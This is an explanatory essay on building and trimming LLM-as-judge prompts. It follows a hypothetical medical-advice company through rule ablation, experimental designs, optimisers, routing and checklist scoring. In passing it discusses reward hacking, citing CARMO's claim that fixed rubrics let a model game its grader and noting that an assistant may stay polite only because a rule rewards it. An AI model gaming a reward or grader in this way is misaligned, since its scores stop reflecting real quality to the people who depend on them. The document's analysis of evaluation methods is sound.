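Removing one rule at a time undervalues rules that prevent the same errors, like the two rules against overdoses earlier. If either one is enough to prevent the same ten errors, removing just one brings none of them back, so each rule appears to have no value. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates the same problem with training data. Removing a single point from a cluster leaves a classifier unchanged, so every point with a close neighbour gets a value of zero.

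The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this by averaging the effect of adding a rule over every order in which the list could be built. Each overdose rule comes before the other in half of those orders and gets credit for ten errors there, so its value is five. The Shapley value can also mislead, because five copies of a rule would be worth only two errors each, and a builder who deleted every low-scoring rule would delete all five. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compares the Shapley value with single removals for trimming a prompt's context, and found single removals reasonable on a small budget but less accurate.

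Computing exact Shapley values requires testing every subset of the list. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, tested all 8,192 combinations of their prompt components, but their only task was the sum 3+2, and each reply was one token. A 20-rule list has about a million subsets, so testing them all on the 200 editing answers would take about 210 million calls.

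A Plackett-Burman design, which engineers use to find the few important factors among many, needs only 24 prompts. As *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications* (2026) explains, N runs can handle up to N − 1 factors if N is a multiple of four. For the medical list it works like this:

1. A published table assigns rules to the 24 prompts. Each rule appears in 12 of them, and any two rules appear together in six.
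2. The judge runs every prompt on the 200 editing answers, which takes 4,800 calls. Testing the full list and 20 single removals would take 4,200.
3. A rule's estimated effect is the average accuracy of the 12 prompts with it minus the average of the 12 without it.

Each estimate uses all 24 runs instead of two, so random variation between runs affects it much less. The method also credits each overdose rule with five errors, its fair share, because the other rule is missing from half the runs.

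The drawback is that interactions between rules can distort the estimates for other rules, because the table balances every pair of rules but not every group of three. Suppose both overdose rules are absent from four of the 12 prompts with the alcohol rule and from only two of the 12 without it. If leaving both out causes ten errors, the alcohol rule will wrongly appear to cause about 1.7 errors. *Use Factorial Design To Improve Experimental Reproducibility* (2018) describes a way to untangle such effects in a 12-run design, but it works only if no more than four factors matter. The company should treat the results as tentative and retest the rules that seem likely to cause errors, alone and in pairs.

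A more important weakness for studying prompt overload is that the average prompt in this design has only about ten rules. If overload begins at 15, most runs will have too few rules to trigger it, so a rule that looks harmless in this test can still lower accuracy in the full list.

Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, developed experimental designs in which every prompt has the same number of components. In their example, Llama 3.1 8B solved 200 school mathematics problems under 21 prompts, each containing three of 15 optional instructions. They compared nine designs, testing the three instructions that looked best and the three that looked worst under each design on new problems. For eight of the nine designs, the worst three lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points from a baseline of about 83%. The best three never raised it by more than 1.8 points, roughly one standard error. An experiment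 of this size can detect a very harmful rule but probably not a slightly helpful one.

If every prompt in an experiment has the same number of rules, each rule's measured effect is relative to the rules that could have taken its place. The experiment can therefore be used to rank the rules, but not to tell whether the list is too long.

### Separating content from count

If the alcohol rule does lower accuracy on the other 19 rules, the cause could be its content, the addition of any twentieth rule, or the extra text alone. Control prompts can separate these explanations. The figures below are invented and larger than most real effects would be.

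| Prompt | Agreement on the other 19 rules |
|---|---|
| 19 rules | 92% |
| 19 rules plus filler text as long as the alcohol rule | 91% |
| 19 rules plus an unrelated rule of the same length | 89% |
| 19 rules plus the alcohol rule | 86% |

Here, one point of the loss comes from length, two from having another rule to judge, and three from the alcohol rule's content. Better wording might recover the last three points. To recover the two points lost to judging an extra rule, the company would have to drop a rule or move one to a separate call.

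The additions should all go in the same position, because moving the other rules can change verdicts too. The company should also run the 19 rules in several random orders. If agreement ranges from 90% to 93% across orders, the one-point loss from filler is too small to distinguish from the effect of order. In the interference study described earlier, shuffling the rules changed nearly as many verdicts as adding unrelated ones.

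Filler is hard to write because text about a new topic may itself distract the judge. Lauziere and colleagues used a single underscore as filler, which is too short to stand in for a 40-token rule. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) tested whether an instruction was necessary by deleting it, and also by replacing it with a sentence marked as background, an optional suggestion, or a related but non-binding note. The company could likewise replace the alcohol rule with a note that some answers mention alcohol and that this needs no verdict. This would keep the topic and length about the same while giving the judge one fewer rule to apply.

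### Verdicts that change with the wording

Some verdicts flip whenever anything in the prompt changes, and in an ablation these flips can look like the effect of a rule. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) looked for signs that a particular verdict is unreliable. Five open-weight judges chose the better of two answers under three wordings of the rubric. The standard wording asked for the better or correct answer, the strict one said that an answer with any material error should lose, and the third told the judge to check the facts and the instructions first. Each judge saw each wording with the answers in both orders, which made 30 judgments per item.

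With the standard wording and original order, the majority vote was wrong on 37.1% of items from LLMBar, a test of instruction following, and on 21.0% from LLMEval², a set of general comparisons. Ba and colleagues then scored each item's risk without using human labels. The score rises when the judges are divided, when a judge departs from what the others' verdicts predict, and when changes in wording or order shift the judges' preferences. In the lowest-risk half of the items, the error rate was 23.8% on LLMBar and 16.0% on LLMEval². The LLMEval² figure comes from only 20 items in each of five random splits, or about three errors per split.

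Agreement between judges did not reliably mean they were right. In one item from another benchmark, Chatbot Arena, every judge picked the same wrong answer. The clearest sign of a problem was that their preferences shifted when the answers swapped places.

The study used the different wordings to find doubtful verdicts, not to find the best wording. The medical company can do the same by running its full prompt in a few wordings and orders and asking a second doctor to check the answers whose verdicts change. It should keep those answers in the test set, because they are the hard cases and dropping them would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

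### Rare failures

An ablation on random traffic can make an important rule look useless. If 1% of answers recommend a dangerous dose, a random sample of 300 will include about three of them and has a 5% chance of including none. Even if the rule catches all three, accuracy rises by only one point, which is far too little to detect with 300 answers.

The company therefore needs a separate test set for each rare failure that matters. For doses, it might collect 60 dangerous answers from incident reports or have doctors write them. It would then add 60 safe answers that look similar, such as a high dose that is correct for an unusual condition. Commey calls these hard negatives. Without them, a judge that rejected every answer containing a large number would get a perfect score.

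Suppose the judge catches 40 of the 60 dangerous answers without the dose rule, and with it catches the same 40 plus 14 more. The two versions disagree on 14 answers, and the version with the rule is right on all of them. The exact p-value is about 0.0001, which is strong evidence that the rule helps the judge catch dangerous answers. The 300 random answers couldn't show this. The company should report this result separately, because mixing the 120 extra answers into the random set would make overall accuracy depend on how many extra answers it had collected.

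To weigh the benefit against interference, the company has to estimate the benefit in normal traffic. In 1,000 answers, about ten will be dangerous, and the rule will catch 2.3 more of them on average. The random set shows how many other verdicts the rule makes wrong, and the company has to decide how many of those errors it would accept to avoid missing one overdose. Even if the judge caught all 60 dangerous answers, its true miss rate could be almost 5%.

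## Shortening a judge prompt without losing coverage

Now that the medical company can test a rule, it can start cutting its list of 20 rules. The easiest cuts take an afternoon of editing, and the hardest require training a new model. Any cut can lose coverage, and accuracy on ordinary traffic is a poor way to detect the loss, because a removed rule can't produce a wrong verdict.

### Deleting rules that never change a verdict

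The first candidates for removal are rules that every answer passes or every answer fails. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) started with a benchmark of 1,000 Brazilian chats and 12,920 yes-or-no rules written by a model, about 13 per chat. Three judges applied the rules to answers from 16 models. The researchers then removed rules that every answer passed or failed, rules that the two best models failed while the worst passed, and rules whose verdicts changed between repeated runs. Together these filters removed 34.9% of the rules.

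The average gap between neighbouring models then rose from 2.22 points to 3.26, or 47%. The rise is mostly arithmetic, because a rule that every model passes adds the same amount to every score, and removing it makes the remaining differences a larger share of the total. If the deleted rules had contributed nothing to the gaps, the gaps would have grown by 54% (12,920 / 8,408), so those rules did carry a little information. The result shows that a third of the rules did little for the ranking. It doesn't show that a judge applies a shorter list more accurately, because the researchers filtered verdicts that the judges had already given with the full list in the prompt.

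Suppose all 500 of the medical company's labelled answers pass a rule that requires politeness. The true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 600 rude answers a month if the assistant writes 100,000 answers a month. Before deleting the rule, the company should write a few rude answers and check whether any other rule catches them. Deleting the rule from a reward-model prompt is even riskier, since the assistant may be polite only because the rule rewards it.

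How often a judge mentions a rule is also a weak guide to whether the rule can be cut. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) divided the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network, into 177 rules and gave it to models. They asked two open-weight models to quote the rules behind their decisions on 1,000 posts, and neither model ever quoted 40.1% of the rules. Some of those rules cover matters such as copyright and ban evasion, which would rarely come up in a sample of posts chosen for sex, violence and abuse.

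Adding the policy's detailed definitions and exceptions to one-sentence label descriptions raised F1 by up to 25% and roughly halved the share of ordinary posts that the models flagged. Adding the platform's general principles as well slightly raised that share again. The principles make up half of the policy's 3,014 words, so a builder who had to shorten this policy should probably cut them first.

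### Merging duplicates

Two rules that always get the same verdict can be merged, but it is hard to tell from their wording which rules those are. Shen and colleagues had a model look for duplicates and told it to count a new rule as overlapping if an existing rule covered at least 70% of its meaning. By their definition, "be concise" duplicates "avoid unnecessary verbosity", and so does any rule that only narrows an existing one. Applying this definition to the medical list would remove a rule about chest pain because the general rule on emergencies already covers it. But someone may have added the narrow rule because the judge kept missing chest pain.

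Small changes to the question can reverse the answer. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of how AI companions describe themselves, had a model judge whether 15 pairs of similar entries were redundant. The model merged all 15 when asked whether they shared a theme, one when told that different subject matter made them distinct, and six under a third wording. Even two human coders agreed on redundancy barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.02).

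*Rubricon* (2026) tried to fix this by combining several model calls. It lost distinct rules when it removed every rule that any call had flagged, and it left duplicates when it removed only the rules that all calls had flagged. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) removes only rules with identical text, partly because merging rules changes the weights. If the plain-language and jargon rules are worth two points each and the merged rule is worth two, language counts for half as much as before. That is an improvement in the medical company's case, but the company should choose the new weight deliberately.

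Comparing two rules' verdicts is a safer way to decide whether to merge them than comparing their wording. The company already has a doctor's verdicts on every rule for 500 answers. If the verdicts on the plain-language rule and the jargon rule differ for only five answers, someone can read those five and write a merged rule that handles them.

### Replacing patches with a principle

The medical list has gained separate rules for chest pain and for sudden weakness on one side of the body, each added after a bad answer. Both are cases of one principle, which the company could write with a borderline example:

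"The answer tells the user to get urgent care if waiting could cause death or lasting harm. Mild chest tightness after exercise needs care the same day, even if the user calls it minor."

The principle also covers emergencies that nobody has written a rule for yet, such as a severe allergic reaction. It relies on the judge's medical knowledge, which is reasonable for chest pain but not for anything the company decided itself, so a maximum dose from the company's table has to stay in the rules as a number. Summarising a whole policy at once is riskier, because a summary can drop rare qualifiers.

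The evidence for adding an example is mixed. Majumdar and colleagues gave models ten past decisions for each label instead of detailed rules. With typical examples, the best model did as well as it had with the full policy. With the examples most similar to the post in question, performance fell sharply because the models flagged too many posts. The study didn't test adding one borderline example to a rule, so the company should check that its chest example doesn't make the judge require responses to recommend urgent care for ordinary muscle soreness.

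MemAlign, a tool for adjusting judges to human feedback, makes a similar division automatically. Databricks says it extracts general guidelines from reviewers' comments and stores specific examples separately. MLflow, the open-source project that includes MemAlign, reports that the tool produced better judges than several prompt optimisers on ten datasets, at a cost of $0.03 instead of $1 to $5. These are the developers' own figures, and they don't show how much of the gain came from separating guidelines from examples.

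### Stating which rule wins

One sentence about which rule takes precedence can replace several exceptions. For example, the company's rule against sending people to a doctor for minor ailments could end with "This doesn't apply if the urgent-care rule does."

When a prompt doesn't make clear which rule takes precedence, different judges settle the same conflict differently. In the Bluesky study, Gemma 4 often labelled a post rude where Qwen 3.5 called it safe. Gemma more often quoted the definition of rudeness, while Qwen quoted the exceptions for harsh but substantive criticism and for crude language that attacks nobody. Both models' prompts included the definition and the exceptions, so stating an exception wasn't enough to make them agree. Two people who reviewed these disagreements preferred the same decision in only 40% of cases, which suggests that the policy was unclear.

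Giving one rule precedence over another loses coverage when the winning rule is too broad. If the judge treats any mention of pain as a possible emergency, the rule about minor ailments will never apply. If the judge checks each rule in a separate call, the program that combines the verdicts has to apply the precedence instead.

### Moving rules into code

A program can count words, check that a required notice is present and compare links with a list of approved sites. It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. Judges do some of these checks poorly. In the instruction-following test described earlier, GPT-4o passed about three times as many answers as the programs did when there were ten instructions to check.

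However, code checks the form of an answer, not its meaning. A search for brand names misses misspellings, and a program that looks for doses above 4,000 mg won't catch "two tablets every two hours" unless it has the tablet's strength. The company should move a rule into code only if it can state the rule exactly. For doses, code can instead flag answers that mention a medicine and leave the verdict to the judge.

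### Automatic prompt optimisers

Software can also do the rewriting. GEPA, a widely used optimiser, has a language model read some of the cases where a prompt failed and propose a revision. It keeps a pool of prompts that do well on different cases, so that a revision that fixes one problem doesn't replace a prompt that handles another.

When the starting prompt is short, optimisers usually lengthen it. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a judge that checks whether a support agent collected a customer's address correctly before reissuing a card. GEPA expanded the judge's prompt from about 12 lines to 80, adding definitions, edge cases and a four-step decision tree for deciding whether an address was needed. Accuracy rose on held-out cases, and agreement between most pairs of seven judge models rose from near zero to a kappa above 0.7. Here too, detail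 helped because it supplied missing information, as the original prompt had ignored whole categories of case.

Lengthening a prompt can also bring much smaller gains. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA lengthened the prompt for a model that reviews an agent's tool calls from 358 tokens to 1,599, which improved results by 1.5 points on one kind of task and 2.8 on another. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) found that question-answering prompts kept growing after their scores had levelled off.

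Some of the text added to a prompt only addresses individual past cases. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tracked an agent's prompt as GEPA expanded it from 5 lines to 103 and then 195. The additions included lessons for particular test tasks, with exact file paths and error messages. A judge prompt could accumulate rules for old cases in the same way.

In *ESPO*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trace this growth to two features of GEPA. It works from only a few errors at a time, so it writes rules for symptoms, and it chooses among prompts using a small test set, where a wordy prompt can score best by luck. Their optimiser first groups all the errors into three to seven patterns. It then proposes several kinds of revision, including merging redundant rules without adding length and removing rules that apply too often. Finally, it resamples the test cases 20 times and chooses the prompt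 that wins most often, breaking ties in favour of the shorter one.

Across seven benchmarks, the resulting prompts averaged 1,004 characters and 74.7% accuracy, compared with 1,878 characters and 70.9% for GEPA's. None of the tasks was judging, and every run began with a deliberately bad prompt, such as an instruction to refuse to answer. The experiment therefore shows that an optimiser can avoid bloat while repairing a short prompt, but not that one can safely shorten a list of 20 rules that already works fairly well.

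An optimiser can also fit the judge too closely to recent traffic. Kleinkop and colleagues changed the mix of conversations partway through a stream and compared each optimised judge with the original prompt. In streams that began with low human scores, they tested one method that rewrites the rule list on GPT-5.4-nano. Its average error was 58% lower than with the original prompt before the change, 12% higher just after it, and 25% lower by the end. These are medians of three runs, so the exact sizes are uncertain. If the medical company's recent traffic is mostly about coughs and colds, an optimiser may well drop or weaken the judge's rules on pregnancy.

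### Loading only the rules a case needs

A judge doesn't need a rule about doses in pregnancy to grade an answer about a sore throat. If the company stores its full list of rules outside the prompt and loads only those that apply to each question, it can cover more cases without making each prompt longer.

In *CARMO*, Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) go further and have a model write new criteria for each question before it scores the answer. They argue that a fixed list makes reward hacking more likely. For example, a list that rewards thoroughness might favour bullet points when a student needs an analytical essay on Napoleon. They report a 2.1% improvement on RewardBench, the predecessor of the benchmark that Lail used.

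They also prove that any fixed list can fail completely. For any finite set of criteria c₁ to cₙ, there is some true measure of quality R for which

smallest possible average of (R − weighted sum of the criteria − constant)² = variance of R

No weighting of the criteria predicts the standard R better than guessing its average every time. The proof constructs an R that is uncorrelated with every criterion on the list, which shows that such a standard exists but not that a real company's standard resembles it. Gupta and colleagues present the theorem as an insight into failure rather than a refutation of fixed lists. Freshly written criteria can also miss what matters, and they won't include a company's own dose limits unless the model is given them.

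For a new medical question, *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) finds 20 similar questions and shows a model the rules doctors wrote for them. The model then writes rules for the new question. Without these examples, the model's rules matched the doctors' rules poorly. *Rubricon* tried expert-written rules from other tasks as examples and saw no improvement, possibly because the tasks were too different.

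Dhole and Agichtein also tested how specific the doctors' own rules should be. Judges picked the better answer more often with rules written for the question than with 37 shared rules, five general ones or none, because both good and bad answers tended to satisfy the general rules. But the test favored specific rules. The bad answers came from a model that had followed rules for unrelated questions, so they were unlikely to meet the specific ones.

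Dhole and Agichtein's measure of lost coverage, Missed@τ, may be the most useful part for the medical company. It is the share of reference rules that have no generated rule with a similarity of at least τ. A company that selects rules from a fixed list doesn't need a similarity score. It can have a doctor mark which rules apply to each conversation, then count how many of those the software failed to load.

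This count matters because a routing error silently removes a rule from the prompt. A reviewer can find a misapplied rule from the wrong verdict, but a missing rule produces no verdict, so an answer that breaks it can still pass every other check.

Suppose the judge catches 87% of violations of the pregnancy rule with all 20 rules in the prompt and 90% with a short list. If the software recognises 95% of the conversations where the rule applies, the short list catches 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, of violations overall, which is worse than the long prompt. The software must recognise 96.7% of those conversations for the short list to match the long prompt. It will tend to miss the less obvious ones, such as when a user writes "I'm 12 weeks along" and never uses the word "pregnant".

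### Screening and grouping

A lightweight classifier can decide which answers the judge sees. Bluesky's moderation system shows the risk of setting the classifier's thresholds too high. A commercial image classifier scores each picture, and fixed rules turn the scores into labels. For instance, a picture gets the self-harm label only if it scores 0.96 or more. On a random sample of posts, everything the system labelled was unsafe, but it found only 12% of the unsafe posts. Some of the unsafe posts it missed needed a human moderator, because the classifier doesn't handle categories such as rudeness. Still, a judge that saw only the labelled posts could not have caught any of the others.

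A screen should miss almost nothing, even if it sends the judge many harmless cases. Majumdar and colleagues tested Shieldstral, a small safety model, as a moderator. It did badly in that role because it flagged 34% of the random posts, almost all of them harmless. But it caught 96% of the unsafe ones, so using it as a first screen would have cut the judge's traffic by two thirds. The recall figures are consistent with a total of only 24 unsafe posts, of which Shieldstral would have missed one and Bluesky's system 21.

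Splitting the policy into groups avoids routing, because every case goes through every group. Majumdar and colleagues gave open-weight models examples instead of detailed rules. Ten examples for each of nine labels wouldn't fit in one prompt, so they split the labels across three calls. One call covered the four sexual labels, another graphic images and self-harm, and the third intolerance, rudeness and threats. Each call included only its own labels and examples, plus a set of safe posts. If several groups flagged a post, the software kept the label that came first in a fixed order of severity.

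With this set-up, Gemma 4 caught 92% of the unsafe posts in the random sample, up from 67% with the full policy in one call. But precision, the share of its flags that were correct, fell from 42% to 31%. Switching from rules to examples could explain both changes, since GPT-5.6, which presumably didn't need the split, also caught more unsafe posts and lost precision. However, combining groups tends to add false alarms. If each of three groups wrongly flags 2% of safe posts and the errors are independent, together they wrongly flag 5.9%.

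### Fixing the rules and checking the evidence

RULERS, a scoring method, leaves the length of the list alone and tries to make its application more reliable. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, describe three stages:

1. A model converts a human marking scheme into a checklist. The software then locks the checklist, so the judge uses exactly the same version for every text.
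2. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence from the text. A program checks the citations where it can.
3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 texts that people have scored, converts the marks into a final score. It also matches the spread of scores to the human one, which corrects a judge that is too strict or too lenient.

The table shows the weighted kappa between GPT-4o mini's scores as judge and human scores. The second row gives the result for a single overall score with the same statistical correction.

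| Method | Argumentative essays | Summaries | English learners' essays | Descriptions of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.240 | 0.492 |
| One overall score, corrected | 0.541 | 0.366 | 0.345 | 0.561 |
| RULERS without the locked checklist | 0.677 | 0.341 | 0.506 | 0.548 |
| RULERS without evidence | 0.683 | 0.374 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| RULERS without matching the spread | 0.657 | 0.340 | 0.491 | 0.504 |
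| Full RULERS | 0.708 | 0.398 | 0.529 | 0.614 |

Correction explains part of the gain, but the checklist adds much more on both sets of essays. On the summaries, the full method's lead over a corrected overall score is about the size of the standard error. Removing any stage lowered agreement on all four datasets. The average drop was 0.064 for matching the spread, 0.045 for locking and 0.030 for evidence, though most of the individual drops are within the noise. With Llama judges, a simpler checklist method did better than the full method on the summaries.

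If the conversion drops a rule, locking the checklist means the judge skips that rule for every text, so the company should compare the checklist with the original before locking it. Citations work better for rules about what an answer says than for rules about what it leaves out. A judge can quote the sentence that recommends an ambulance, but if the answer never asked about pregnancy, there is no sentence to quote.

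*JudgeProfile* (2026) also supports taking the weighting out of the prompt. It used labelled comparisons to find the six attributes that best predicted the reference verdicts. Applying numerical weights to those attributes outside the prompt was 1.8 to 2.8 points more accurate than writing the attributes into the prompt as rules. The method needed a lot of labels, typically about 2,100 for each data source.

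### Training a judge on the policy

Training the judge is the option that takes the most resources. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta for three kinds of policy violation. The judge wrote out its reasoning and a verdict, and training rewarded verdicts that matched expert labels. With a few hundred labelled examples, this often matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on tens of thousands. On one task, training on only the 61 examples where the untrained model gave differing answers across repeated attempts worked as well as training on all 677.

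When the researchers rewarded only correct verdicts, the judge's reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, followed by a bare label. They added rewards for format, for a target length and for reasoning that another model judged faithful to the policy. On one task, the full set of rewards raised Qwen3 8B's F1 from 0.49 to 0.61, although the confidence intervals overlap.

None of this shortened the prompt, because the policy stayed in it during training and use. A company could try removing the text after training, but the judge could then apply only the rules it had learned from its examples. If 0.5% of answers break the pregnancy rule, 600 random examples contain about three violations. A trained judge can also be hard to update. Meta trained Llama Guard on a fixed list of harms. When Majumdar and colleagues tested it on the random Bluesky posts, its F1 was 0.14 with its own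 list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. The general model it was built from scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy.

### The medical list, rewritten

The medical company doesn't need to train anything. It can reduce its 20 rules to a core prompt of six:

1. Statements about diseases and drugs are correct.
2. The answer sends the user for urgent care if waiting could cause death or lasting harm. Mild chest tightness after exercise needs care the same day, even if the user calls it minor.
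3. The answer doesn't recommend a visit for a minor ailment. This doesn't apply if rule 2 does.
4. A reader with no medical training can understand every sentence, and the answer explains any technical term.
5. The answer names the likely causes.
6. If the user may be thinking about self-harm, the answer gives the crisis line.

A prompt with 200 tokens of instructions and six rules of 40 tokens each is about 440 tokens long, within the 400 to 600 that OpenAI recommends for its moderation models. The self-harm rule rarely applies, but it stays in the core because a routing error could lead to a death.

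A second call applies seven rules about medicines. It runs only when a word list or a small classifier detects that the answer mentions a medicine. Three of the rules come from splitting the old rule about age, pregnancy and other medicines, since judges often give credit when an answer meets only part of a compound rule. For each original rule, the table shows where it went and an answer that the new system must mark as failing.

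| Original rule | New place | Test answer that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Medical statements are correct | Core 1 | Says antibiotics cure flu |
| Sends emergencies to emergency care | Core 2 | Tells a user whose throat is swelling to wait |
| Sends chest pain to emergency care | Core 2, as the example | Calls tightness after exercise a strain and suggests rest |
| Sends sudden weakness to emergency care | Core 2 | Suggests a nap for a drooping face |
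| Sends young babies with a fever to urgent care | Loaded into the core call for children | Suggests waiting when "my ten-week-old feels hot" |
| No visits for minor ailments | Core 3, below core 2 | Sends a two-day cold to a doctor |
| Plain language | Core 4 | Uses long, tangled sentences |
| No medical jargon | Core 4, merged | Says "myocardial infarction" without explaining it |
| Names likely causes | Core 5 | Gives advice on a rash but no cause |
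| Gives the crisis line | Core 6 | Offers only sympathy to "I don't want to be here any more" |
| Asks about age, pregnancy and other medicines before a dose | Medicine call, as three rules | Asks only about age |
| No single dose above the company's limit | Medicine call, merged with the next rule | Doubles the permitted dose |
| No daily total above the limit | Medicine call | Combines two products that both contain paracetamol |
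| Warns about drug interactions | Medicine call | Suggests ibuprofen to a user on warfarin |
| Warns about alcohol | Medicine call, only for drugs that interact with it | Suggests metronidazole without a warning |
| Follows the company's list of drugs to avoid in pregnancy | Medicine call | Suggests a listed drug to a user who is "12 weeks along" |
| At most 300 words | Code | Has 301 words |
| Ends with the standard notice | Code | Leaves out the notice's last sentence |
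| Links only to approved sites | Code | Links to a lookalike address |
| Is polite | Deleted, with a monthly check of a sample | Mocks the user in an otherwise correct answer |

The alcohol rule stays in the prompt because the test was inconclusive about whether deleting it would help. In the medicine call, it no longer affects verdicts on answers that mention no drug. The baby rule depends on routing. If the software fails to detect the child, the urgent-care rule may still catch the mistake. The politeness rule has no such backup, so the mocking answer will pass the automated checks, and only the monthly sample can catch it.

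Suppose 40% of answers mention a medicine. With a 1,000-token answer, the core call takes 1,440 input tokens and the medicine call takes 1,480, so the average per answer is 1,440 + 0.4 × 1,480, or about 2,030. That is almost the same as the 2,000 tokens the original joint prompt took, but no call now has more than seven rules.

Each test also needs a near-identical answer that should pass, and both answers must go through the whole system, including the software that decides whether to make the medicine call. An answer that says "take a couple of whatever painkillers you have" names no drug or dose, so a word list would probably miss it. The company can look for more cases like this by running every rule on a random 1% of traffic and reading the answers that fail a rule the software hadn't loaded for them.
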